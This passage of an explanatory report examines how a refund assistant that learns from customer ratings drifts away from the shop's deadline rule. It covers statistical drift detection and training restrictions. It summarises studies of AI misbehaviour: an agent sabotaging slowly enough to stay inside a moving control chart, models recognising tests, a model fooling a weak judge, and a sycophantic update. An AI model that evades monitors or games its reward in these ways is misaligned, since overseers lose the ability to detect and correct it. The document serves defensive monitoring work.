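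Experiments on the users' side have had mixed results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a purpose-built copy of YouTube's interface. In the main experiments, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, either from balanced recommendations or from a list in which three out of four shared the slant of the last video. The slanted lists changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so this is weak evidence about the effects of months of use.

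Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. They also began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Earlier experiments that switched off algorithms on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback loops in recommenders, summarises earlier research in which even large experiments reached opposite conclusions.

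Liu and colleagues found that people's behaviour changed within half an hour. For a shop, this matters more than the null result on opinions, because a customer can add a hospital visit to a message without changing their opinions.

### Where the comparison with refunds fails

A recommender has no stated rule for how many books it should recommend, so when a feed moves from books to games, people can reasonably disagree about whether the new feed is worse. But a refund on day 33 for someone with no reason for an exception plainly breaks the shop's rule.

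The shop can also ask its assistant why it paid. The answer may be unreliable, since Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave kind-sounding reasons for harmful advice. But an employee can compare the answer with the customer's message and the rule. A recommender's score for a video gives an employee much less to check.

Refunds are harder in another respect. Hardt proves that when a recommender uses only the order of its scores, retraining can recover the right order even if clicks depend mostly on where the system placed each item and only a little on the item's quality. The right order is enough for a feed, but a refund assistant has to approve or deny each request. It could rank every hospital patient above every customer without a reason and still give refunds to both groups.

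Customers also start the conversation, while a recommender's users choose from what it offers and may not know that they are training it. Someone asking for a refund can invent a new reason and share it with other customers if it works. This makes the refund desk more like the bank in Perdomo and colleagues' paper than like a video feed. The loop may also be slower, because customers have to tell each other what worked, whereas a recommender can change what its users see the next time they open the app.

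Finally, customers still remember what worked after a shop restores an old checkpoint, just as X's users kept following the accounts they had found. Suppose the shop with k at 2 becomes alarmed in round 4, when it is granting 56% of late requests, and goes back to an assistant that grants every late request that cites a hospital and a tenth of the rest. In the next round, 30% of late customers cite a hospital, and the restored assistant grants 37% of requests. The rate then falls towards 21%, but stays above the 12% that the same assistant would have granted before anyone had learned what to write.

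## How can drift be told from noise and from wanted learning?

The refund bill is a poor measure of drift because customers can drive it up without any change of policy. The shop has to send the same messages to different checkpoints and work out whether a difference in the answers comes from chance, from the exception it wanted the model to learn, or from drift.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. GPT-4 also answered fewer of the sensitive questions. A service can therefore change a lot in three months under the same name. But two snapshots can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual, and outsiders could only guess which changes OpenAI had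 wanted. A shop knows its own refund rule, so it can decide in advance which changes it would welcome.

### Four groups of messages

A probe set is a fixed collection of test cases that the shop keeps out of training and runs on every checkpoint. For the refund assistant, it could have four groups of cases, and staff would decide the right outcome of each case beforehand.

The granted exceptions are late refund requests from people who were in hospital, some long and apologetic and some curt. The near-miss cases are late requests with no justification. Some should include tempting details, such as slippers bought for a hospital visit or a claim that a staff member has already agreed. The ordinary cases include refund requests on day 20, which the assistant should grant, and requests three years late, which it should refuse. The last group covers unrelated rules, such as those on discounts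 and delivery charges, with and without a mention of a hospital.

| What the model learned | Granted exceptions | Near-miss cases | Ordinary cases | Unrelated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital exception | more refunds | as before | as before | as before |
| A looser deadline | more refunds | more refunds | as before | as before |
| General leniency | more refunds | more refunds | as before | more concessions |
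| Leniency when a hospital comes up | more refunds | more refunds if a hospital is mentioned | as before | more concessions if a hospital is mentioned |
| General strictness | fewer refunds | as before or fewer | some on-time refunds refused | fewer concessions |

Only the first row is the learning the shop wanted. The other rows could be policy drift.

The shop should keep the four results separate. If each group has 400 cases and the grant rate rises by five points for near-miss cases alone, the average over all 1,600 cases rises by only 1.25 points. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same problem when monitoring an AI product for falling quality. A test that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, no matter how much of the budget was spent on checking, while separate tests for each topic could detect it.

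### Counting changed outcomes

A simple way to compare two versions is to count the cases on which they choose different outcomes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for evaluating deployed systems, define this as

D = P( g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x) ),

where x is a request and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses, such as answering, passing the request to a person or authorising a payment. If two checkpoints differ on 20 of 400 cases, D is 5%.

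D can detect changes that the grant rate misses. If a new checkpoint pays 20 customers whom the old one refused and refuses 20 whom the old one paid, the grant rate stays the same, but D is 10%. But D doesn't show whether a change was an improvement, so a model that correctly learns the hospital exception will also have a high D on that group. As Abbas and colleagues point out, D also misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

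Chance affects D too. Suppose a checkpoint has a 5% chance of paying each near-miss customer. Two runs of it will differ on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of cases. If the next checkpoint pays 10% of them, D rises only to 14%. A D of 14% therefore means little until the shop has compared the old checkpoint with itself. Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran such a check, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that two runs of the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

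Successive values of D also can't be summed to get the total change. If D is 1% at each of ten updates, the last checkpoint could differ from the first on 10% of cases, or on none if the same answers kept switching back and forth.

### Last week's version is the wrong baseline

Suppose the assistant grants 5% of near-miss requests at launch, and the rate rises by half a percentage point a week. Each week the shop tests the new checkpoint on 400 near-miss cases and compares it with the previous one. The standard error of the difference between two grant rates p and q is

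√( p(1 − p)/400 + q(1 − q)/400 ).

In the first week, with rates of 5% and 5.5%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, three times the half-point change the shop is trying to detect. A conventional test at the 5% level would show a significant difference about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. To detect a half-point change reliably in one week, the shop would need about 31,000 cases for each version.

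If the shop compares the new checkpoint with the launch version rather than last week's, the gap grows every week while its standard error grows only slightly. After ten weeks the rates are 5% and 10%, a gap of five points with a standard error of about 1.9. The same test would detect this change 77% of the time. A shop that compared each checkpoint only with the previous week's could have approved all ten updates.

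These figures assume that the 400 answers are independent. Giving both versions the same cases usually makes the comparison more precise, because some cases are harder to refuse than others whichever version answers. Using paraphrases makes it less precise. In Kaplan's data, similar answers to different wordings of a question made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large. If the variance tripled here, the standard error after ten weeks would be 3.2 points, and a five-point gap would no longer be clear evidence of a change.

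A fixed baseline can also raise alarms over wanted learning. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) showed this with five simulated agents that learned by asking each other questions. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves its normal range. A chart with a range fixed early on raised repeated alarms over the agents' learning, while one that took its range from the last 200 rounds did not.

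The researchers then made one agent replace up to 75% of its real answers with a planted phrase. The moving chart detected the change when the agent reached that rate within ten rounds. When the increase took 800 rounds, the range moved with the measurements, so they mostly stayed within it even as the other agents became steadily less accurate. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all genuine learning and catch every slow saboteur.

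Refund drift can happen without a saboteur, but it is slow in the same way. The shop can avoid much of the dilemma because it has already sorted its cases, whereas Helm and colleagues' chart summarised all 50 questions together, including those whose answers were supposed to change. The right answer to a near-miss case stays the same until the shop changes its rule, so a fixed baseline for that group doesn't count wanted learning as drift. If the shop changes the rule, someone has to relabel the cases and choose a new baseline, which also leaves a record of who approved the change.

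### Adding up small excesses

Comparing only the latest checkpoint with the launch version ignores the weeks in between. Five readings in a row that are each slightly high are stronger evidence than one. The CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", uses them all. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. To detect a rise, it keeps a running total

C_i = max( 0, C_(i−1) + x_i − T − K ),

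where x_i is this week's grant rate, T is the target (here the launch rate of 5%) and K is a small allowance for chance. Each week the shop adds the excess over the target, subtracts the allowance and resets the total to zero if it has become negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, H.

A common choice is to set K at half the standard deviation of a single reading and H at five standard deviations. With 400 cases and a rate of 5%, one standard deviation is 1.09 points, so K is 0.54 and H is 5.4. The table shows the total if each week's reading exactly matches the rising rate. Real readings would scatter around these values.

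| Week | Grant rate | Excess over 5% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6.5% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 7.5% | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 8.0% | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The alarm comes in week 6. If the target were the previous week's rate instead, the excess would be half a point every week, just under the allowance, and the total would stay at zero however long the drift continued. A test that accumulates evidence therefore still needs a fixed baseline, as Helm and colleagues also point out.

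The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms for these settings. That is about nine years for a shop that tests weekly, and a little over three months for one that tests a new checkpoint every five hours. This average holds only if the shop knows the launch rate precisely. If the true rate was 5.5%, the error would use up nearly all of the allowance every week, and false alarms would become far more frequent. The shop should therefore run the launch checkpoint through the probe set many times before it sets the target.

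### Looking again and again

Many teams repeat an ordinary significance test after each update, and every run can raise a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and over a year of weekly tests it is 93%. Tests that share a baseline are not independent, so the true figures would be somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

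Li ran a test on a moving window of recent scores, repeating it after every new score. The test raised an alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset. In runs with a real change, some alarms came before the change.

One remedy is to treat the evidence as a series of bets. Suppose the shop starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the grant rate for near-miss cases has risen from 5% to 10%. Each refund multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. If the rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

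0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1,

so the bet is fair and the shop can't expect to gain. A result known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the shop checks. If the rate really is 10%, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.0207 per answer, and the stake reaches 20 after about 145 answers.

The guarantee makes the test slower to detect drift that starts late. During 400 answers with no drift, the stake typically shrinks to about a thousandth of its starting value. If drift then begins, the test needs around 470 answers to detect it instead of 145. CUSUM avoids this delay because it resets its total to zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

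Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a betting test that compares a current model with a fixed baseline. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program gives each answer a number, b for the baseline and b′ for the current model. The stake is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier scores which differences to bet on. The tolerance ε makes every bet slightly worse, so that changes too small to matter don't trigger an alarm. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and saved ten checkpoints of each. With no tolerance, the test detected even the least altered Llama 3 checkpoints almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 prompts. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

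Li also compared a betting test with Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, after setting both to raise few false alarms. On one subtle change, the betting test succeeded in 97% of runs and Page–Hinkley in 8%. On the second dataset, the rates were 83% and 40%. These results come from one kind of data and don't show that CUSUM would do badly on refunds.

These calculations are easier to trust for a probe set than for live conversations. Each probe starts a new conversation, so one answer can't influence the next, whereas real customers learn from earlier answers. Xie (2026) therefore argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitors of live use should treat conversations as a dependent process and use tests designed for dependent data. Xie's suggested responses to an alarm include an audit, human review and suspending a feature. At the refund desk, staff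 could handle late requests themselves while they read the answers that had changed.

### Checking the instrument first

Kaplan treats a probe set like a laboratory scale, which technicians test by weighing the same object twice and weighing objects of known weight. The study is only analogous to the refund example because it concerns faults learned by imitation rather than exceptions rewarded by users, but its method would transfer almost unchanged.

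Kaplan wrote 30 questions on whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't require, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each had six wordings. Another 35 were harmful requests from an existing test. The "known weights" were versions of two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 6,000 medical questions. The share of training answers containing subtly harmful advice ranged from none to all, and the rest of the training was the same.

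To measure noise, Kaplan asked each model version every question twice. On the questions about resources, the two results typically differed by about three points. In two of the 40 versions, the difference was large enough to look like a real change, which is about as many as a 5% error rate would produce. The AI judge that classified the answers caused only 2% to 16% of the variation, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better judge.

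Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the probes would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the questions about resources, this was about three points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. By the same formula, the shop could use its 400 independent near-miss cases to reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 10%, but not a much smaller one. Even if two checkpoints both granted exactly 5%, the shop could rule out only changes larger than about 2.5 points, or five weeks of drift in the example.

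The main comparison was with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice, not with the original. Correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and that of Qwen without reasoning by 31. A shop that compared its latest checkpoint only with the launch version could therefore blame its exceptions for a change that any training would have caused. To find the cause, it needs a control checkpoint trained on the same data without the ratings of granted exceptions.

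The next table shows how much less often Qwen turned down unneeded resources than the version trained on correct advice, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged when it reasoned before answering, but had drifted by 30 points when it didn't. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the difference, even when Kaplan cut the reasoning off early. The reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so the model does not seem to have been disguising bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that training on plain questions and answers may mainly have changed how the model responds when it doesn't reason first.

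A refund assistant could pass every test on near-miss cases and then start granting refunds in those cases when the shop shortens the assistant's reasoning to save money. The shop should therefore test with reasoning on and off. It should also run the checkpoints it compares on the same server, because Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model differed by up to three points between servers.

### Distance from the starting model

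The shop could also compare the probabilities behind the answers. KL divergence, which developers use during training to keep a model close to an earlier version, can also serve as a warning sign afterwards. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tested this on three models of about a billion weights. They trained each model on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. After each task, they used a fixed set of prompts to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved from those of the original model.

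Across 18 checkpoints, those with higher KL divergence tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.68. The correlation was −0.85 when the models learned arithmetic last, but only −0.29 when they learned it first, which could easily be chance. Qwen's KL divergence was high after the arithmetic training, but it was still more accurate on average than before any training. Paula and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for describing drift but not yet reliable enough to set a threshold for intervening.

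Such a threshold would be hard to set for refunds, because a harmless change in wording can produce a larger KL divergence than a change in the grant rate. The divergence between a grant rate of 10% and one of 5% is 0.0207. If the assistant used to open its replies with "Hi" or "Hello" equally often and now chooses "Hello" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37, about 18 times as large. Paula and colleagues measured only the first token of each reply, which at a refund desk is often part of a greeting. A jump in KL divergence is a good reason to run the full probe set, but a low value doesn't prove that the assistant still applies the deadline.

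### When the probes mislead

A probe set stops working if its cases get into training. In a system that learns from its conversations, this can happen by accident when test conversations are logged with real ones. It can also happen when an engineer sees the assistant fail a probe and adds the correct answer to the training data. The assistant may then pass that probe but still fail similar cases. Anthropic found a similar problem when training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but not behaviour in broader audits.

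Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. The shop can get a baseline for the fresh cases by keeping the launch checkpoint and running them on it too. If the launch checkpoint and the updated model both grant 5% of the permanent near-miss cases, but the updated model grants 12% of the fresh ones and the launch checkpoint grants 5%, the permanent cases have probably leaked into the training data.

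Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two AI judges rated how likely Kaplan's probes were to come from a test, and the average score was six out of seven. Drift was no smaller on the more test-like questions about resources than on the others, which is mildly reassuring about drift that a model isn't trying to hide. Kaplan did not test a model that hides drift on purpose. Probes based on real messages would be harder to recognise. For example, the shop could take a genuine request from a hospital patient, delete the sentence about the hospital and use it as a near-miss case.

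AI judges can change too. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge scores both versions, but this fails if the provider updates the judge in between. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) reports that an effect measured with GPT-4o as judge in May 2026 had vanished in June, and attributes this to an unannounced update. The evidence is weak, because Liu reached the model through an intermediary service, and the effect returned later in June through a different one.

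Li's remedy is a set of "anchors", fixed examples with human scores that the current judge repeatedly rescores. The product being monitored can't affect these scores, so if they shift, the judge has changed. Li replaced one Gemini model with another that gave slightly higher scores and used 200 anchors, with one check for every five ordinary items. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. With 50 anchors and a quarter as many checks, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each. Li also told a judge to score more strictly, which made the product look worse than it was. Even when the monitor waited for up to 300 more items before attributing the drop to the product, it made that mistake in ten of 120 runs on the first dataset and none on the second.

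The refund desk depends less on judges than most uses of AI do, because its payment records show whether the assistant issued a refund. The shop needs a judge mainly for replies that promise money without paying it. If the shop keeps all the assistant's old replies, it can score them all again with one version of the judge.

Drift is hardest to find in cases that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update because none of them measured sycophancy, and more runs of the same tests would not have helped. The shop can take a random sample of real first messages from customers, on any subject, and run them through both the launch checkpoint and the current one. Staff then read the cases where the outcome differs more often than it does between two runs of the launch checkpoint. This could reveal that the assistant has begun to waive delivery charges for people who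 mention a funeral, even if no probe covers funerals. It would not reveal that the assistant now tells late customers it could have paid if they had been ill, because it still refuses them and the outcome is unchanged.

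## What limits the drift, and at what cost?

A shop that finds its assistant paying customers who are late and have no excuse can restore an earlier checkpoint, but training on the next batch of ratings will push the assistant in the same direction again. To prevent this, the shop has to restrict what the assistant learns, and a restriction that blocks the drift may also stop it from learning the hospital exception, which the shop wants. Most research on such restrictions tests whether models still refuse harmful requests after further training on other material, so the results apply to granted exceptions only by analogy.

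### The KL penalty as a price

The usual restriction in RLHF is the KL penalty. In the form given by *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training maximises the average, over conversations x and replies y, of

r(x, y) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ),

where r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the penalty as a price. The model can earn more reward, but it has to pay for raising the probability of replies that were unlikely under the reference model. The best trade-off multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

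When a refund request can only be paid or refused, this raises the score for paying (the number that σ turns into a probability) by the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose the reference model pays 5% of late customers who give no reason, the reward model rates paying one point higher than refusing, and β is 0.5. The score rises by 2, and the assistant pays 28% of them. If β were 0.1, the score would rise by 10, and the assistant would pay more than 99%.

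A larger β keeps the assistant's answers closer to the reference model's, but it does so for hospital patients as well, because the penalty doesn't distinguish answers that should change from those that shouldn't. If the reference model also pays 5% of patients and the reward for paying them is the same, the assistant ends up paying 28% of them too.

### Which model to stay close to

A developer can turn the price into a hard limit by rejecting any checkpoint whose KL divergence from the reference model is too large. What this guarantees follows from Pinsker's inequality, which holds for any outcome:

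|P(outcome) − P_ref(outcome)| ≤ √(KL/2).

Suppose the shop compares each checkpoint with the previous one and allows a divergence of 0.001. Each update can then change the chance of a refund by at most √0.0005, or about 0.022. After 100 updates these changes could add up to 2.2, and since no probability can change by more than 1, the per-update limit puts no effective limit on the total change. If the shop instead allows a divergence of 0.02 from the launch model, the chance of a refund stays within 0.1 of its launch value, no matter how many updates follow.

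The first limit, which applies to each update separately, does allow large drift. An assistant that pays 5% of near-miss customers can end up paying 95% of them after about 50 updates, each within the limit of 0.001. With a new checkpoint every five hours, that takes less than 11 days. A limit of 0.02 on total drift from the launch model would cap the share at just under 10%.

However, applying the fixed limit to every kind of request would also block the hospital exception. Raising hospital refunds from 5% to 95% requires a divergence of 2.65, more than 130 times what the limit allows. Even the harmless switch from "Hi" to "Hello" would exceed the limit.

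The training formula averages the divergence over all conversations, which leaves room for such changes but can also hide a large change in rare cases. If one conversation in 200 is a late request with no reason, raising the grant rate for these requests from 5% to 95% adds only 0.013 to the average, so the new checkpoint would pass. A strict limit on the near-miss cases alone, applied to the outcome instead of the wording, would be safer. It would not block any learning the shop wants until the shop changes its rule.

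Developers still have a good reason to update the reference model, because a fixed one limits how much a model can learn. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) periodically replaced the reference model with the current one while training models to summarise online posts. With this method, a billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% with a fixed reference. Three of the four models tested improved. On more general instructions, the fixed reference worked slightly better for two of three models.

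They also show that after i rounds with a moving reference, the best policy is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/i. In the refund example with β at 0.5, the assistant would pay 28% of customers with no reason after the first round, 74% after the second and 96% after the third.

Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with automatically checked answers. They replace the penalty with a method that steers training towards weights where small changes have little effect on the reward, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. When a weak AI judge graded mathematics answers, a model trained without any restriction learned to fool the judge and solved only 1.9% of test problems. It solved 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the new method. The method is unlikely to protect a refund rule, because a reward model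 that predicts five stars for an unjustified refund is already accurate.

### Going back part of the way

Noukhovitch had earlier worked on a method that moves the model back instead of moving the reference forward. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023), the researchers kept a second copy of the model whose weights were a running average of the main model's. At intervals, they reset the main model to the averaged weights and the copy to its starting weights.

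They tested this on two small models, one translating French into English and the other translating that English into German. The training data contained only French and German, so nothing directly checked the English in between. With a KL penalty, the English fell from 36.3 to 30.8 on a standard translation score. With Elastic Reset it ended at 36.3, and the German was almost as good as with the KL penalty (32.9 against 33.2). In a later test, they trained a chatbot with seven billion weights to answer technical questions in ways that people would upvote. The share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 11.0% to 7.8% with ordinary training but stayed at 11.0% with Elastic Reset.

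Performance on the main task dipped after each reset and then recovered. At a refund desk, this could mean turning away hospital patients until the assistant had relearned the exception. A reset also weakens the exception along with the laxity that came with it. When reset halfway back from the end of its training, the two-weight assistant pays 50% of hospital patients and 18% of customers with no reason. Training on the same ratings then raises both shares again. Frequent resets would limit the drift, but they would also keep interrupting the wanted learning.

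### How much of the past to keep

How fast a learner drifts also depends on how much old experience it keeps. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analyzed this in one of the simplest learners, a program that stores the average of n points, accepts a new point if it lies within a distance r of that average, and updates the average after each accepted point. They studied attackers who feed the program misleading data, but the arithmetic is the same for well-meaning customers.

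Suppose a program pays any refund requested within 10 days of the average day of its past refunds. The average of its 1,000 past refunds is day 20, so the limit is day 30. A refund on day 30 raises the average slightly, which also raises the limit, and the next customer asks at the new limit. The limit keeps rising this way, even though every refund is within the limit in force at the time.

If the program keeps every case, the k-th of these refunds is one case among n + k and moves the average by r/(n + k). After i refunds, the total shift is

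r · [ 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ] ≤ r · ln(1 + i/n),

so a shift of D times r takes at least n(e^D − 1) refunds. If the program instead drops one stored case at random for each new one, a refund moves the average by r/n on average, however many came before it. The same shift then takes only D · n refunds.

| Shift in the limit | Refunds needed, all cases kept | Refunds needed, 1,000 cases kept |
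|---|---|---|
| 10 days (r) | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 20 days (2r) | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 50 days (5r) | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping every case gives a lot of protection against a large shift but little against a small one. It also slows down learning that the shop wants. If the business changes after the program has stored 100,000 cases, the program needs another 100,000 to move even halfway to the new average.

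A language model has no such list of cases, but its learning rate has a similar effect. A constant rate gives each new batch as much influence as the last, like the program that keeps 1,000 cases. A shrinking rate is like keeping every case, so the assistant would learn this year's exceptions much more slowly than last year's. Even a shrinking rate may not be enough, since Kongsilp's shopping models got worse although their learning rate halved every four days.

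The table assumes that every new request comes right at the limit. Ordinary requests around day 20 would pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov prove that if a share ν of the requests pushes outwards and the rest are ordinary, the expected shift for the program with limited memory does not exceed r · ν/(1 − ν), however long the process continues. With ν at 5%, this bound is about half a day. A lasting shift of 50 days would require more than five out of six requests to push outwards.

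This bound assumes that ordinary requests stay the same and that the program learns from all of them. Both assumptions may fail at a refund desk, because customers adapt to what the assistant grants and most leave no rating. The shop may therefore have to supply the ordinary cases itself.

### Replaying and protecting the rule

Replay means mixing old or specially written cases into each new round of training. At the refund desk, these cases could show the system correctly refusing late customers who have no excuse and correctly refunding customers on day 20. The choice of cases matters, since the general safety examples used by Williams and colleagues did little against harmful behaviour that users had rewarded.

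In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared simple replay with a more elaborate method. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model with seven billion weights, on medicine, law, computer code, finance and science, in that order. After each subject, they measured a safety score that combined refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias.

| After training on | No protection | 10% safety examples mixed in | SafeAnchor |
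|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Simple replay slowed the loss of safety but didn't stop it. Replay also preserves whatever rule the replayed cases follow. If the shop extends the deadline to 45 days, replaying the old refusals will keep training the system on the old deadline until someone relabels them.

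Most of SafeAnchor's advantage comes from projection, which removes part of each update before it reaches the weights. In the two-weight refund assistant, if the shop protects the weight for lateness, projection removes the half of each update that would change that weight and keeps the half that raises the weight for hospital stays. The assistant can then learn to pay 95% of hospital patients while still paying only 5% of customers with no reason.

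A language model has no single weight for lateness, so Guo and colleagues had to find which combinations of weights to protect. They took 500 examples of correct refusals and helpful answers and calculated which combinations affected these answers most. On average, about eight combinations per layer accounted for 90% of the variation. During training on a new subject, they subtracted the part of each update that lay along those combinations. They recalculated the combinations after each subject.

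Strict projection lowered the average score on the first three subjects from 62.7 to 58.3, presumably because some of the protected combinations were also useful for medicine, law or code. Relaxing it in layers that mattered less for safety recovered more than half of the loss. The method would block any change a shop wanted to make if that change needed the protected combinations. If the shop decided to accept everyone up to three days late, the update would change only the weight for lateness, so strict projection would remove the whole update.

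After each subject, SafeAnchor also checks whether the model refuses noticeably fewer harmful requests than the original did. If so, the model gets 200 extra training steps that include safety examples. Even so, safety fell by about two points per subject and was still falling after the fifth. One possible reason is that SafeAnchor's KL penalty uses the model from before the latest subject as its reference. Guo and colleagues did not test the original model as a fixed reference.

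### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

A developer could also discard training examples that would change the model too much. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each example would change the weights and trained only on the 20% of each batch closest to the middle of the range. The models learned four tasks in turn. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests, averaged over the four stages.

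| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% |
| All examples, with KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% |
| Middle of the range | 10.2% | 18.3% |

Training on fewer examples explains part of the improvement, particularly for LLaMA, since random selection also helped. The KL penalty barely helped, although it discouraged drift from the original safety-trained model. It set no hard limit on that drift, and if the researchers calculated it only on the training tasks, it also did little to keep the answers to harmful requests from changing.

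The strongest examples typically had target answers very different from what the model would have written, such as one word instead of a paragraph. A justified exception is such an example, because the assistant would usually have refused it. The method would probably discard hospital refunds as disruptive, and the assistant would never learn the exception. Correct refusals barely change the weights, so the method might discard many of them too.

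The selection also took 51% more computing. Choosing the weakest examples instead improved safety further, with 8.4% compliance for Qwen2.5, but lowered scores on the new tasks by about one or two points.

### Refusals that survive further training

How well a rule survives may also depend on how the model learned to state it. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, noticed that safety-trained models often give the same refusal to very different harmful requests. Half of one Llama model's replies to such requests began "I cannot provide information". They suspected that a model both learns and loses a stock phrase like this easily.

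To test this, they trained three models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones. In one version, the answers to harmful requests were fixed refusals. In another, each answer explained what was harmful about that particular request. They then trained both versions on another 10,000 ordinary requests. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers before and after this further training.

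| Model | Fixed refusals | Refusals specific to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 35% → 61% |

Specific refusals left every model safer at the end than fixed ones did, but their effect did not always fade more slowly. Harmful answers from Qwen rose by 30 percentage points with specific refusals and 26 with fixed ones, so Qwen ended safer with specific refusals because it started safer. With specific refusals, only Llama clearly kept more of what it had learned. When the researchers used preference pairs, which are closer to ratings, the final difference was only two to four points.

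Specific refusals therefore seem worth writing, but they can't replace continued checks. They didn't make the models noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests, so at first they may not block much of the learning that is wanted. If the shop later extends its deadline, though, it will have to replace a larger and more varied set of refusals.

### Can drift be undone?

The shop could retrain the current model on correct refusals instead of returning to an old checkpoint, and so keep the other things the model has learned. Whether this works may depend on how long the drift has lasted.

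In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language with a known grammar, then continued training them on sentences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sentences with the dropped rules but could still interpret them long afterwards. Their internal representations of those rules hardly changed at first and faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

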